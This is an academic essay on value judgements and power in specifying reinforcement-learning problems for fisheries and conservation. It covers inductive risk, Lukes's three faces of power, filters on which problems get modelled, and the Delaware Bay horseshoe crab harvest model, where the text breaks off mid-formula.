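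Specifications that agree on a coarse action can still disagree on a finer one. If the manager must also set a quota, and takes everything above the stock level the specification treats as best, the quota from the same stock of 80 is 55, 30 or 17.5 units, depending on which of the three specifications is used. Whether specifications appear to agree also depends on what the developer compares. The walleye rules gave nearly the same total catch, but they differed for anglers who wanted trophy fish.

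Premise 3 can fail as well. Two aeration schedules for a wastewater tank might meet the same discharge limit at the same cost, and then nobody has reason to care which one the operator uses. Douglas also accepts that values play little or no role when there is hardly any uncertainty, or when nobody could foresee the consequences of a mistake. Disputes over fish and rivers are rarely like that, because several groups usually want the same fish or the same water.

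### Inductive risk

Premise 4 is easy to defend for the reward and the discount factor, since neither describes anything that fish do. It is harder to defend for the simulator, which is supposed to describe the real fishery. One might expect good evidence to settle which simulator to use, which would let the developer keep at least this part of the specification free of values.

The main argument against value-neutrality concerns *inductive risk*, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we rightly ask for much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that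 a batch of belt buckles is sound.

The point can be put in numbers. Let $p$ be the probability that a hypothesis is true, $A$ the harm done by accepting it if it is false, and $B$ the harm done by rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it does less expected harm when

$$(1-p)A < pB, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

If passing a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the drug should pass only if the probability that it is safe is above 99.9 per cent. If the two possible mistakes about the buckles are equally bad, a probability above 50 per cent is enough. A scientist who has to declare a fish stock healthy or unhealthy also needs values for $A$ and $B$, but in her case the two harms fall on different people, since overfishing hurts crews in later years and a needless closure hurts this year's crews.

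Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves value judgements, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) uses the example of a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might give to children and a vet might give to pet monkeys. Suppose the doctor needs to be 99.9 per cent sure that the batch contains no active virus, the vet needs to be 90 per cent sure, and the evidence supports 95 per cent. The vet should use the batch and the doctor shouldn't, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will mislead one of them. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey argued that scientists should instead report the probability and let each user apply their own values.

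Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 95 per cent means accepting a hypothesis about the probability, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses of this kind either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account bears no resemblance to ordinary science, where textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

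*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) applies the argument to the work that leads up to a conclusion, rather than to the final conclusion itself. It examines a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists have judged the same slides of liver tissue at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and their counts differed each time. The seven experts in 1990 couldn't agree on how to classify the growths, so they voted.

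If a pathologist examining the livers of rats given dioxin calls every borderline growth harmless, dioxin looks safer, and regulators may allow too much of it. If she calls every one a tumour, they may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from her would normally help, but the rats on the two higher doses had other liver damage that she would recognise, so she could still tell which they were. The probability of cancer that an official eventually sees rests on dozens of these decisions, which he can't undo.

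More data would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. With 50 rats in each group, researchers couldn't detect that a dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. Fisheries scientists have a similar problem when a single net haul is ten times the usual size. The haul could be a real shoal or a recording error, and whoever deletes it lowers the estimate of the stock.

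### Betz's defence of hedging

Betz replies that the argument assumes scientists must give plain answers. He says they can instead report a range, run several models, vary the significance level, or say only that an outcome is possible. His "frank scientist" tells policy makers which consequences of each option she can rule out and which she can't, and lets them decide how much risk to take. He points to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose guidance to its authors distinguishes six levels of understanding. What they report ranges from a full probability distribution at the highest level to a statement that the process is poorly understood at the lowest.

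Douglas objects, as Rudner did, that a statement of uncertainty can itself be mistaken, so somebody has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "plutonium is toxic", which nobody hesitates to act on. This seems right but incomplete. A scientist who reports only that the stock could be anywhere from 50 to 500 tonnes runs very little inductive risk, but she also tells the fleet very little. Betz concedes that it is worth investigating whether overly careful advice is useless or ignored, as critics fear.

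Later philosophers are divided. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that science advisers can't avoid value judgements for practical reasons, including the form in which they have to communicate their results. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that some trade-offs in research can't be resolved by any formal method or general rule. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, takes a position in between, arguing that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, without expecting to remove it.

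An RL developer is in a harder position than any of the scientists in this debate, because her simulator has to produce a next state. A scientist can report that the growth rate is poorly known, but the developer has to give the simulator a value. She can have it draw a different growth rate for each training run, but she must then choose the range and how likely each value is. If she leaves out unlikely growth rates that would lead to collapse, the program will never learn to avoid it.

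### A system that must output one action

A policy gives one action for each state, so the output can't be hedged either. Suppose all that scientists know is that the largest catch the stock can bear this year lies between 6 and 14 tonnes, with every value equally likely. They can report exactly that, but a policy has to turn it into a quota. Let $A$ now be the harm from each tonne caught above the limit and $B$ the harm from each tonne that boats could safely have caught but didn't. The quota $q$ with the lowest expected harm satisfies

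$$P(\text{limit} < q) = \frac{B}{A+B}$$

The best quota is 8 tonnes if overfishing is three times as bad as forgone catch, 10 if the two are equally bad, and 12 if forgone catch is three times as bad as overfishing. A manager who picks 10 acts as if a tonne of overfishing and a tonne of forgone catch did equal harm, even though that quota may look neutral because it is in the middle.

Jeffrey's arrangement doesn't transfer easily to RL. The doctor in his example hears the probability first and then applies her own values. An RL program needs the reward before it can start training, so officials who want to supply the values have to do so before they see any results.

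Some systems hand the decision to a human expert when the program's uncertainty is high, an option included in Chapman and colleagues' survey of methods. But somebody has to decide how much uncertainty is too much, which raises Rudner's problem again. The fleet also needs a catch limit while the expert deliberates, and any interim limit is itself an action, whether it keeps last year's quota or closes the fishery.

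Offering a range of policies works better. The developer can train one policy for each of several rewards and tell officials, for example, that if overfishing is three times as bad as forgone catch, the quota should be 8 tonnes. Betz considers such conditional statements value-free because the scientist doesn't assert the part after "if", and he notes that Douglas recommends them too. Multi-objective RL can also learn policies before anyone has agreed how to weigh the objectives.

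A menu of policies restores hedging only for the choices the developer varies. If every policy on the menu outputs a quota, officials can't choose a closure. Menus also have to be short. Five open choices with three options each give $3^5 = 243$ policies, and an official might seriously compare six. A developer who cuts 243 policies to six makes decisions that the official never sees. But she still returns some of the most important choices to the official, which is much better than delivering a single policy with its values already chosen.

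### Dynamic programming as a test case

Almost nothing in the argument so far depends on RL, and Rudner's own examples were drugs and belt buckles. Chapman and colleagues largely accept this, but they think RL differs in that it builds the decision into the model and its solutions are harder to question. Exact dynamic programming is a good test of both claims because it solves the same kind of problem without a neural network.

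Chapman and colleagues are right that RL, unlike a forecast, needs a list of actions and a reward, but so does every other optimisation method, including dynamic programming and a spreadsheet that picks the cheapest option. American duck managers have relied on a formal decision model since 1995, so public agencies were building decisions into models long before anyone proposed RL for environmental management.

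The second difference partly remains. With three states and four actions, as on the Tallapoosa, there are only $4^3 = 64$ possible policies, and each can be written in three lines. A boat owner can read them and object to the second line. A deep RL policy may be spread over thousands of numbers in a network, none of which means anything on its own.

But much of this contrast comes from the size of the problem. Nobody can read a dynamic programming table with a million rows, and Q-learning on a three-state river would produce a table as short as the original. Anyone with access to a trained network can also give it a state and see which action it outputs. The walleye networks had only one or two inputs, few enough to plot the whole policy on a page. A policy with forty inputs can't be plotted that way, but dynamic programming couldn't have solved a problem that large.

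Dynamic programming has one advantage that size doesn't explain. Once the calculation has settled, it gives the best policy for the specification. If that policy looks wrong, then barring a programming error, either the specification is at fault or the person objecting is mistaken. With deep RL, training may also have failed, as it apparently did for one of the walleye networks. So when a fishing village objects that a quota set by deep RL doesn't account for its interests, the developer may not know whether the reward left them out or training failed, and the village can't tell whether to argue about values or ask for more training.

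Training also adds choices that exact dynamic programming doesn't need, such as shaping terms, the type of network and when to stop. Chapman and colleagues recommend that developers document how they tune and train their programs, so that the real objectives don't get lost among the technical details. This documentation would help a critic tell whether a problem lies in the goal or in the search for a policy, though it wouldn't make a large network readable.

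### Value-laden, biased, false and illegitimate

A specification is value-laden if the four premises hold for it. This does not make its results false, though people often think it does. Whether a policy scores highest under a given reward in a given simulator does not depend on what anyone thinks of the reward, and someone who hates the reward can check the result by running the code. Douglas insists that evidence and values remain different things; for example, wanting the stock to be healthy is no evidence that it is.

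Bias is a more serious worry. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, defends the value-free ideal by arguing that if we let values influence how scientists justify their hypotheses, we also have to accept practices we rightly condemn, such as slanting a study towards its funder. Douglas tries to prevent this by limiting values to an *indirect* role, in which they may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may not count as evidence.

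That rule forbids wishful thinking, but it doesn't determine whose losses count. A company could follow it faithfully and still demand overwhelming proof before calling a borderline growth a tumour, because regulation would cost the company money. In the notation above, it would set $B$ very low and $A$ very high. Sikorski is right to worry about this. As a remedy, Rudner proposed that scientists be precise about their value judgements, so that other people can see that $A$ is high and ask why.

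A specification isn't illegitimate just because it is value-laden. In *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, Hicks (2023) takes up Holman and Wilholt's point that anyone who rejects the value-free ideal should first understand what purposes it served. One purpose, on Betz's account, was to stop experts from setting public goals. A legislature that openly debates a reward function and votes for it serves this purpose, even though the function is full of value judgements. The purpose is not served when a programmer never looks at the default discount factor, although she put none of her own values into it.

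## Power over objectives, agendas and assumptions

A developer who writes a specification may have power over boat owners, villagers or the agency that hired her, depending on what counts as power. Political scientists developed three definitions of power in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly while arguing about who ran American cities.

### New Haven and Gary

In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He looked at whose proposals succeeded and who vetoed other people's. Different people prevailed in each area, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Dahl measured *decision-making power*, the ability to make one's preference prevail in an open choice.

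Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this method misses the proposals nobody dares to make. In New Haven, a citizens' commission neither initiated nor vetoed the plans of the mayor, Richard Lee, and Dahl took this as a sign that it was nearly powerless. But Dahl had also noticed that Lee was very good at guessing what the commission would accept. Bachrach and Baratz thought it just as plausible that the commission was powerful enough to keep Lee from proposing anything it would dislike. They were describing *agenda-setting power*, the ability to determine which options and objectives come up for choice.

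Bachrach and Baratz looked for a conflict, or at least for people whose complaints were never heard. In *Power*, the social theorist Steven Lukes (1974) argues that the most effective use of power is to prevent conflict from arising, by shaping what people want or think is possible. Applied to models, this becomes *world-making power*, the ability to shape what people take for granted about the situation.

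One of Lukes's main examples is air pollution in Gary, Indiana, a town that US Steel had built. Matthew Crenson found that the company's reputation for power kept dirty air off the political agenda for years without the company doing anything. Its executives "would just nod sympathetically" when activists approached them, and agree that pollution was terrible. One activist said later that something might have come of it "if only there had been a fight". Crenson also compared interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Lukes places the Gary case on the border between agenda-setting power and his own third kind of power.

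Dahl's critics may have exaggerated their differences with him. Under his general definition, one person has power over another to the extent that he can get her to do something she wouldn't otherwise do. Baldwin points out in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that this already covers all three kinds of power. Dahl once showed how to define some 14,000 types of influence. Baldwin thinks the dispute was really about how to detect power. It also makes sense to use the three ideas this way in a fishery, as three places to look for influence that a record of votes would miss.

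### The mapping to states, actions and rewards

Chapman and colleagues applied Lukes's scheme to RL in their 2022 paper. The fishery examples in the right-hand column below are only illustrations.

| Kind of power | Where it lies in RL | In a fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Setting a particular reward and carrying out the policy that results | The trawler owners get total catch as the reward, although anglers object |
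| Agenda-setting | Determining which forms of reward and which environments are possible | The software accepts only rewards measured in tonnes landed |
| World-making | Shaping what people take for granted, such as the states, the actions and the dynamics | Everyone thinks of the fishery as one stock, one fleet and one yearly quota |

This mapping is a useful checklist, but the part of the specification doesn't always show which kind of power is involved. The mapping puts the list of actions under world-making. On the Tallapoosa River, the list of options for the dam did not include a higher water intake. If a boating club had asked for one and the modellers had refused to include it, that would have been agenda-setting power in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, because people with a known complaint couldn't get their option considered. It would have been world-making power only if people on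 the river had come to regard the intake as fixed, like the rainfall.

The discount rate can fall under any of the three headings. Officials may argue openly over whether it should be 1 or 4 per cent, an agency may rule that the rate isn't up for discussion, or it may never occur to anyone that a catch in 2050 could count as much as one today. The code is the same in each case, so telling which kind of power is at work requires knowing what people asked for and what they were told.

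Setting a reward changes people's behaviour only once an agency adopts the resulting policy, and public agencies have hardly begun to use reinforcement learning to set quotas or dam releases. Developers therefore have little decision-making power over fisheries so far. They can gain power over agendas and assumptions earlier, because a published model can influence which options officials discuss even if nobody ever runs the policy.

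### When officials keep the final say

Chapman and colleagues argue that whoever formulates a problem gains agenda-setting and world-making power, even if the government still makes the decision. They anticipate the objection that an agency only takes advice.

How much power the developer has depends on what the officials would have done without her. In the small fishery discussed earlier, three specifications gave quotas of 55, 30 and 17.5 units for the same stock of 80. Suppose the director of the agency finds anything above 40 absurd, but can't judge between the lower figures and will sign whichever one he receives. He would reject 55, but the developer would still decide between 30 and 17.5 by her choice of specification, and that is a large difference to a crew. If the director instead has his own survey data and would have set the quota at 25 whatever she recommended, she has no power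 over it.

The right to overrule a model matters most when officials have an independent basis for doing so, as the board in Delaware Bay did. An official who sees only one recommended quota, without the alternatives or the reasons for it, has little chance to use that right.

Others can also influence the developer. Suppose she leaves a complete fishing ban off the list of actions because she expects the director to reject it, as he would, since the trawler owners would complain to the minister. Although nobody told her to leave out the ban, the trawler owners had the power over her list, much as New Haven's commission may have had power over the mayor. An investigator who assumed that power belongs to whoever wrote the code would wrongly blame the developer.

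### Copying an old model

Suppose a developer reuses a fish stock model from 1995 because her supervisor used it. The model has no village fleet, so the program trained on it learns to send trawlers into the village's waters. Does the developer have power over the village, even though she has never thought about it?

On Baldwin's reading of Dahl, a developer who harms a village without meaning to probably hasn't exercised power over it, because "getting" someone to do something normally implies a purpose. Lukes allows that people can exercise power without knowing it, but only if they could have found out what they were doing. A drug company that sells a dangerous drug has exercised power over its customers even if its scientists didn't know about the danger, because they could have tested for it. Cigarette companies did not have this power over smokers' health before anyone suspected that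 smoking was harmful. By this test, the developer has exercised power over the village if she could have learned in an afternoon at the harbour that people there live on the fish, but not if the harm comes from, say, a migration route that no biologist had discovered.

The political scientist Clarissa Hayward thinks Lukes ties power too closely to people who can be held responsible. In Hayward and Lukes (2012), *Nobody to Shoot?*, the two debate the example of older American cities, where the housing market works against poor people and racial minorities. Lukes attributes this to power to the extent that identifiable people or institutions, such as a landlord who discriminates or an official who does nothing, could have made a difference. He attributes the rest to structure, the unplanned result of many people's separate decisions. Hayward replies that structural limits on freedom also come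 from human activity, and that scholars of power should examine them too if they are significant, unequal and possible to remedy.

Modelling conventions look a lot like Hayward's housing market. A retired biologist chose one fleet because he had one set of landing records, an agency built its reports around his model, a university taught it, and the developer downloaded it. Each of them may have acted reasonably, and the village still loses its fish. Lukes's test seems better for assigning moral blame, as distinct from legal liability. Hayward's is more useful for deciding which old models to re-examine, because it doesn't require finding a culprit first. Lukes and Hayward agree that people can share political responsibility for a result without any of them being at fault.

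### A specification that everyone accepts

Suppose the developer presents the one-fleet model at a public meeting and everybody approves it, including the villagers. They may really approve, since some of their children earn wages on the trawlers. Or perhaps nobody has told them that a model could treat their boats separately. Or they may know this and keep quiet because the trawler company is the largest employer on the coast. The anthropologist James Scott has argued that people under domination often behave in this last way, pretending to consent in public while dissenting among themselves.

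The main difficulty with the idea of world-making power is that a critic could use it to dismiss any consensus she dislikes as manufactured. If power can produce agreement, then agreement is not evidence that power is absent. Opponents called Lukes's idea of people's "real interests" unscientific and arrogantly paternalist. An American ecologist who tells people in a fishing village that they don't know what they want could face the same criticism.

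Lukes answers that it would be just as arbitrary to treat every absence of complaint as real consent. Claims that power shaped people's consent depend on what those people would have wanted or done if nobody had exercised that power, and he thinks researchers can find indirect evidence about this. They can compare similar people in places where the suspected power is weaker, as Crenson did with his 51 cities. They can watch what happens when control suddenly relaxes, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968. In ordinary times, they can see whether people take opportunities to escape their position. In India, lower castes regularly adopted the customs of higher ones in order to rise, although outsiders often describe the caste system as resting on shared values. Large numbers of Untouchables also converted to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which promised them equality. Lukes concedes that such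 evidence will never be conclusive.

Lukes's best case is also less clear than he suggests. He assumes, in parentheses, that cleaner air in Gary would not have meant unemployment, and Baldwin objects that this assumption is the central issue. A steelworker who accepts dirty air to keep his job has made a trade-off, perhaps a sensible one. In the 2005 second edition of his book, Lukes admitted that people have many interests, which can conflict. That makes the counterfactual harder to apply, because villagers who want both fish and trawler wages may not have one "real" preference to discover.

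It is also unclear why people would adopt beliefs that harm them. Kogelmann (2024), in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, finds the common explanation, that the powerful control schools, churches and the press, incomplete, because if many people would prefer another view, somebody has a reason to supply it. He suggests that such beliefs can benefit the people who hold them, by protecting their self-respect and motivating them to do as well as they can within their limits. A deckhand who believes that the quota system rewards hard work may have an easier life than one who thinks it treats him unfairly. If Kogelmann is right, talking people out of such beliefs can harm them, so a critic of the model should have something practical to offer.

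RL makes part of Lukes's test easier to carry out. The developer can train a second policy whose state includes the village fleet, show the villagers what each policy would do to their catch over ten years, and ask them again. If they change their minds, they probably consented at first because they didn't know about the alternative. If they still prefer the one-fleet version, ignorance of the alternative doesn't explain their consent. She should ask them in private, for the reasons Scott gives. The test still covers only the alternatives she thought of, and she can't use it to find out whether a lifetime of depending on the trawler company has shaped what the villagers want.

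### From monitoring data to a finished tool

In all these cases, somebody has decided to write a specification, but nobody has done so for most environmental problems. Before a problem becomes an RL tool, people have to collect data, build a simulator, usually turn the simulator into a *benchmark* (a standard problem on which researchers compare algorithms), publish results, and get an agency to use the tool. Small differences between regions at each of these five stages multiply. If 80 per cent of one region's problems got through each stage and 60 per cent of another's, 33 per cent of the first region's problems would end up as tools and only 8 per cent of the second's. These percentages are invented, but differences of this kind do exist.

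Objectives, agendas and assumptions begin with the available data. In October 2022, ecologists and computer scientists met at Harvard to discuss which conservation decisions AI could help with. Their report, *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (2023), describes machine learning as best suited to settings with plentiful data, such as images from satellites and automatic wildlife cameras. The labelled satellite datasets come mostly from North America and Europe, and models trained on them may not work elsewhere. What people measure also affects what they study. Research on conservation programmes often tracks forest cover, which satellites can measure, even when the people running the programmes care more about the animals in the forest.

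People can complain about a problem for decades without producing data that a simulator could use. Undark (2020) reports that residents of Avalon, a town near Pittsburgh, were calling local officials about industrial air pollution by the early 1950s. They described black specks on their porch furniture and laundry, and smells like burning rubber that woke them at night. The United States had no Clean Air Act until 1963 and no Environmental Protection Agency until 1970. A telephone complaint is good evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't provide hourly measurements. A researcher looking for a dataset would have chosen a town with instruments over Avalon, possibly one with cleaner air.

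Data are sometimes missing because people have withheld them deliberately, not because anyone neglected to collect them. Publishing the location of an endangered animal helps poachers find it, and Indigenous communities may have good reasons to keep control of what they know. These communities face an unpleasant choice between giving up that control and keeping their knowledge out of the model.

Problems that somebody has already modelled, such as Alberta's walleye, have an advantage at the simulator stage. According to the Harvard workshop's report, decision algorithms have mostly succeeded where an accurate model was already known, as in games and transport systems.

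Benchmarks then favour problems that suit the algorithms. *HIVEX* (2025), a set of environments for research on programs that act in groups, covers wind farm control, wildfire resource management, aerial firefighting, ocean plastic collection and drone reforestation. These are real problems, and most of them involve coordinating equipment, which suits this research. A dispute over who may fish in a bay would be much harder to turn into a benchmark. Once a benchmark exists, other researchers use it because they can compare their scores, so its problems may attract more work than they deserve.

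In their 2022 paper, Chapman and colleagues list five kinds of application: setting quotas, choosing protected areas, enforcing rules, intervening physically in ecosystems and precision farming. Their example of enforcement is a program that plans patrols against wildlife poachers, though similar methods could plan surprise inspections of factories. In the poaching program, the ranger is the learner and the poacher, who may be poor, is part of the environment. Somebody chose that point of view, probably because park authorities wanted the tool and could supply patrol records.

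Citation thresholds filter the field further. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) maps RL environments published between 2013 and 2025. Its search for milestones required at least 8 citations for papers from 2024 and 2025, 30 for papers from 2021 to 2023, and 50 or 80 for older ones. This is a reasonable way to find influential work, but citations are a poor guide to which problems people need solved, because a simulator of one lagoon could be invaluable to the people who fish there and never get 30 citations.

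The last stage may be the most expensive. Participants in the Harvard workshop reported that, in several case studies, the AI model was only a tenth of the work of bringing AI into conservation management. Universities, land managers and funders often disagree about who should do the rest. Sensors, labelling, data storage and checking all cost money, and most of the world's conservation areas are already short of staff and equipment. The 2022 paper also describes tuning and training RL programs as often prohibitively expensive, though that must depend heavily on the simulator. A fishery model with twenty age classes needs far less computing than a global climate model.

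A count of environmental RL studies by problem, region and funder would show how strong these filters are, but no such count seems to be available for the whole field. The evidence for each stage is decent, but the claim that the stages add up to a bias against particular people is mostly inference.

### Private platforms

Companies own some of the infrastructure along this chain. Planet Labs sells high-resolution satellite images, and Google runs a service for analysing environmental data, including images that governments collect. Chapman and colleagues argue that RL would give such companies more influence than ordinary data services do. An RL system has to list the government's options, they say, and the company that sells it may have a financial interest in which ones it includes. The government could therefore lose the power to define the problem even if it still made the final decision.

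They present this as a risk and don't give a case in which a company narrowed the options. But it could plausibly happen without the company intending it. Suppose an agency buys a fishery system that can output only quotas. Two years later, fishers ask for a closure that moves with the young fish. The vendor says this would need a new product, and the contract has three years to run. The agency has meanwhile dismissed the analysts who could have built its own model, so the closure never reaches the agenda, although nobody opposed it.

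Private ownership may matter less in this example than whether the agency can change the list of actions without the vendor's permission, or stop using the vendor. An agency that depends on one overworked professor's unpublished code is in nearly the same position. Open data don't fully solve the problem. Landsat and Sentinel satellite images are free, and many groups have built useful maps from them, but according to the Harvard workshop's report, these groups often have no direct incentive to release the training data or models behind the maps. An agency can download a deforestation map and still be unable to check why its own district is marked as deforested.

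### Whose losses count on the high seas

The most developed criticism of this kind concerns optimisation programs that scientists proposed using to select the areas of the high seas most worth protecting. The high seas lie outside any country's waters and make up around two thirds of the ocean, and governments were negotiating a treaty to protect life there at the time. In *Promoting equity in the use of algorithms for high seas conservation*, Chapman, Oestreich and colleagues asked "for what, and for whom" these programs optimise. The programs are not RL, since they generally choose a map once instead of learning a rule for repeated decisions, but like RL, they need an objective and a set of options.

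A typical program is designed to protect as many species as possible with the least loss to high-seas fishing, which is easy to calculate from global fishing data. But a few wealthy countries do most of that fishing and hold most of the exploration contracts for seabed mining. Most countries at the negotiations had few or no boats or contracts in the data, so their losses and gains barely counted. Because fish move, protecting an area of the high seas can also change how many tuna reach the waters of an island state that has no high-seas fleet.

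In a made-up example, two areas contain equally valuable wildlife. Closing the northern one costs the fishing fleets $10 million and benefits no one else. Closing the southern one costs the fleets $12 million but sends $30 million worth of fish into the waters of island states. A program that counts only the fleets' losses would pick the northern area, while one that counts everyone's gains and losses would pick the southern one.

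Changing the objective may not be enough. A program could maximise the food that spills over into coastal waters, but Chapman, Oestreich and colleagues point out that the extra fish might become cheaper exports for middle-class customers in North America and Asia. The results would show the same tonnage whether an island family ate the fish or a company shipped it abroad. They also say that information about what matters to Indigenous communities is hard to fit into the formats these programs use, not scarce.

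The commentary recommends involving affected communities when the objectives are set, adding local and Indigenous knowledge only with continuing consent, and comparing several nearly optimal maps to see who gains and loses under each. As a precedent for involvement, it cites the Central Arctic Ocean, where Inuit representatives protested at being left out of early declarations on fishing. Some governments then included Indigenous representatives in their delegations, and the resulting agreement set up a research programme that is supposed to draw on Indigenous knowledge. The commentary says it is still unclear how much that knowledge affects the advice.

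The evidence is strongest on the inputs, because anyone can check which flags the fishing vessels fly and which countries sponsor mining contracts. The commentary doesn't show that including the missing interests would move any of the recommended areas. Rerunning one of the programs with estimates of the coastal benefits would test this. If the map hardly changed, the objection would be more about fair procedure than about results. Governments adopted the treaty in 2023 and it came into force in January 2026, so the choice of areas is now a practical question. The commentary and the 2022 paper on RL share three authors, so they shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

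### Are the easy problems the right ones?

Researchers may simply start with problems they can solve, which is usually good sense. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds few well-documented uses of RL outside games, language models and robotics. The successful cases, which include pricing, inventory management and the control of buildings, tend to have a narrow set of controls, good records of past decisions, an existing method to fall back on and limits that prevent costly experiments. A wastewater plant meets these conditions much better than an ocean fishery does, and that is enough to explain why RL was applied to the plant first, without a theory of power.

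A problem's priority can be roughly calculated as its importance times the chance of success, divided by the cost. If fishery A has an importance of 100, a 5 per cent chance of success and a cost of 10, it scores 0.5. If treatment plant B has an importance of 20, a 60 per cent chance and a cost of 2, it scores 6. It is then right to work on B first, even for someone who cares five times as much about A.

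But the 5 per cent chance of success isn't fixed. Suppose fishery A is hard only because nobody has surveyed it, and a survey would add 2 to the cost and raise the chance of success to 80 per cent. The fishery's score would then be about 6.7, slightly above the plant's. Past decisions about what to monitor made the fishery look intractable, so tractability can't be a wholly separate explanation. People also assign the importance scores. The 2022 paper opens with the example of a submarine that carries 200 lethal injections for the starfish that eat the Great Barrier Reef. The reef's managers rank the starfish alongside climate change as a cause of the reef's decline, but a robot can act only on the starfish.

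Crenson's work on Gary suggests a way to test whether industry power, as well as tractability, affects which problems RL researchers choose. Crenson argued that pollution control stalls because its costs fall on a few firms, which resist, while its benefits are spread thinly over everybody. If the same thing happens in RL, then among problems with equally good data, researchers will tend to neglect those whose solution would cost a powerful industry money. If only tractability matters, they won't. Air and water pollution would be good test cases because sensors already measure them constantly, as Chapman and colleagues noted in 2023. Until somebody does this comparison, it seems reasonable to think that tractability mostly explains which kinds of problem researchers choose, and that money and past monitoring explain more about where they work on them.

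Leaving a problem without an RL specification is not always a loss. Participants in the Harvard workshop warned that AI projects can be more complicated and expensive than a task requires, and can distract conservation staff from more suitable methods. A village that wants trawlers out of its bay may achieve more through legal action than through RL.

### Open software and coding agents

The tools for writing a specification are becoming easier to get. The Berkeley group that published the 2022 paper put a growing collection of conservation problems online as open software, so a newcomer can start from a working fishery model and change the reward. AI coding assistants should make this easier still. *BoreaRL* (2025), which presents an RL environment for managing northern forests, discloses that language models helped with coding, finding literature and suggesting ideas, under human supervision.

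That shows AI helping people who could already build such an environment. Showing that a wider range of people is building them would take different evidence, such as a simulator that a fishing cooperative or a tribal government built without a university partner. Coding help also reduces only part of the cost. If the model really is a tenth of the work, somebody still has to pay for the other nine tenths, including the surveys, even when the model is free.

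Coding agents could even strengthen old assumptions. Someone who asks one for "a fishery model" may well get one stock, one fleet, a yearly quota and a discount factor of 0.99, because so many published examples look like that. Other people would then have made the main choices in her specification. But if she knows that she can ask for them, she could have the same agent add the village boats and the spring closure, and see within the hour what difference they make. In 2022 she would probably have needed a graduate student for that.

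## The reward function for horseshoe crabs and red knots in Delaware Bay

For several years, fishers, conservationists and officials on the east coast of the United States have argued in public over the reward function of a fishery model. The model recommends how many horseshoe crabs people may catch in Delaware Bay. It uses approximate dynamic programming rather than deep RL, so it has no neural network, and its policy is a formula with six adjustable numbers. But its developers had to choose states, actions, a reward and a discount factor, as any RL developer does, and public records show who made each choice.

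Horseshoe crabs lay their eggs on the shores of Delaware Bay each spring. Red knots, a type of shorebird, stop there to fatten up on the eggs as they migrate to the Arctic, some from as far away as Argentina. The United States lists the birds as threatened. Fishers use the crabs as bait for eels and conch. Biomedical companies also collect crabs, draw some of their blood, and release them. They use the blood to make a test for bacterial contamination in drugs and vaccines. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC), through which the coastal states manage shared fisheries, sets the yearly bait catch. Most of the argument over that catch is about female crabs, which lay the eggs and also make the best bait.

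### Birds as a condition for catching females

Committees working for the ASMFC finished the first framework for weighing crabs against birds in 2009, and it guided harvests from 2013. The goal was to maximise the crab harvest while maintaining the ecosystem and leaving migrating birds an adequate place to stop. ASMFC's *2021 Revision to the Adaptive Resource Management Framework and Peer Review Report* (2022) describes how the modellers expressed this goal in numbers. Catching females had no value unless the bay had at least 81,900 knots, a figure based on historical numbers, or at least 11.2 million female crabs, 80 per cent of what they thought the bay could support. The modellers used dynamic programming to choose among five harvest packages, from a complete ban to 420,000 males and 210,000 females. Neither population reached its threshold, and the package selected every year was 500,000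 males and no females.

The reward gave the knots no value of their own, so a bay with 80,000 knots scored no better than one with 20,000. The number of knots only determined whether catching female crabs could add to the score. This probably protected the birds better than giving them a modest positive value would have.

The switch had drawbacks. In simulations, once female crabs passed their threshold, the best choice jumped from harvesting no females to harvesting 210,000. Paul Fackler, an expert on decision models who advised the team, thought the switch might also stop the algorithm from finding the best policy. He also thought it didn't work quite as stakeholders believed.

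### The 2021 revision

By 2021 the old software did not run on anything newer than Windows XP. The modellers also wanted a more realistic model of the crab population, in which the number of new adults each year depends on how many crabs spawned nine or ten years earlier. An exact method would have needed a decade of past crab numbers in its state, which was too many, so they switched to approximate dynamic programming.

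The modelers fixed the general shape of the harvest rule in advance and used a computer to search for the six numbers that complete it. For each candidate set, the computer simulated 10,000 possible futures and averaged the total reward. It then altered and recombined the better candidates, a method called a genetic algorithm. The search took about two hours. The discount factor stayed at 1, as in the old framework, so future rewards counted as much as immediate ones.

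The rule for females is

$$H_f = 210{,}000 \times (\eta_f + \eta_k - \eta_f\,\eta_k)$$

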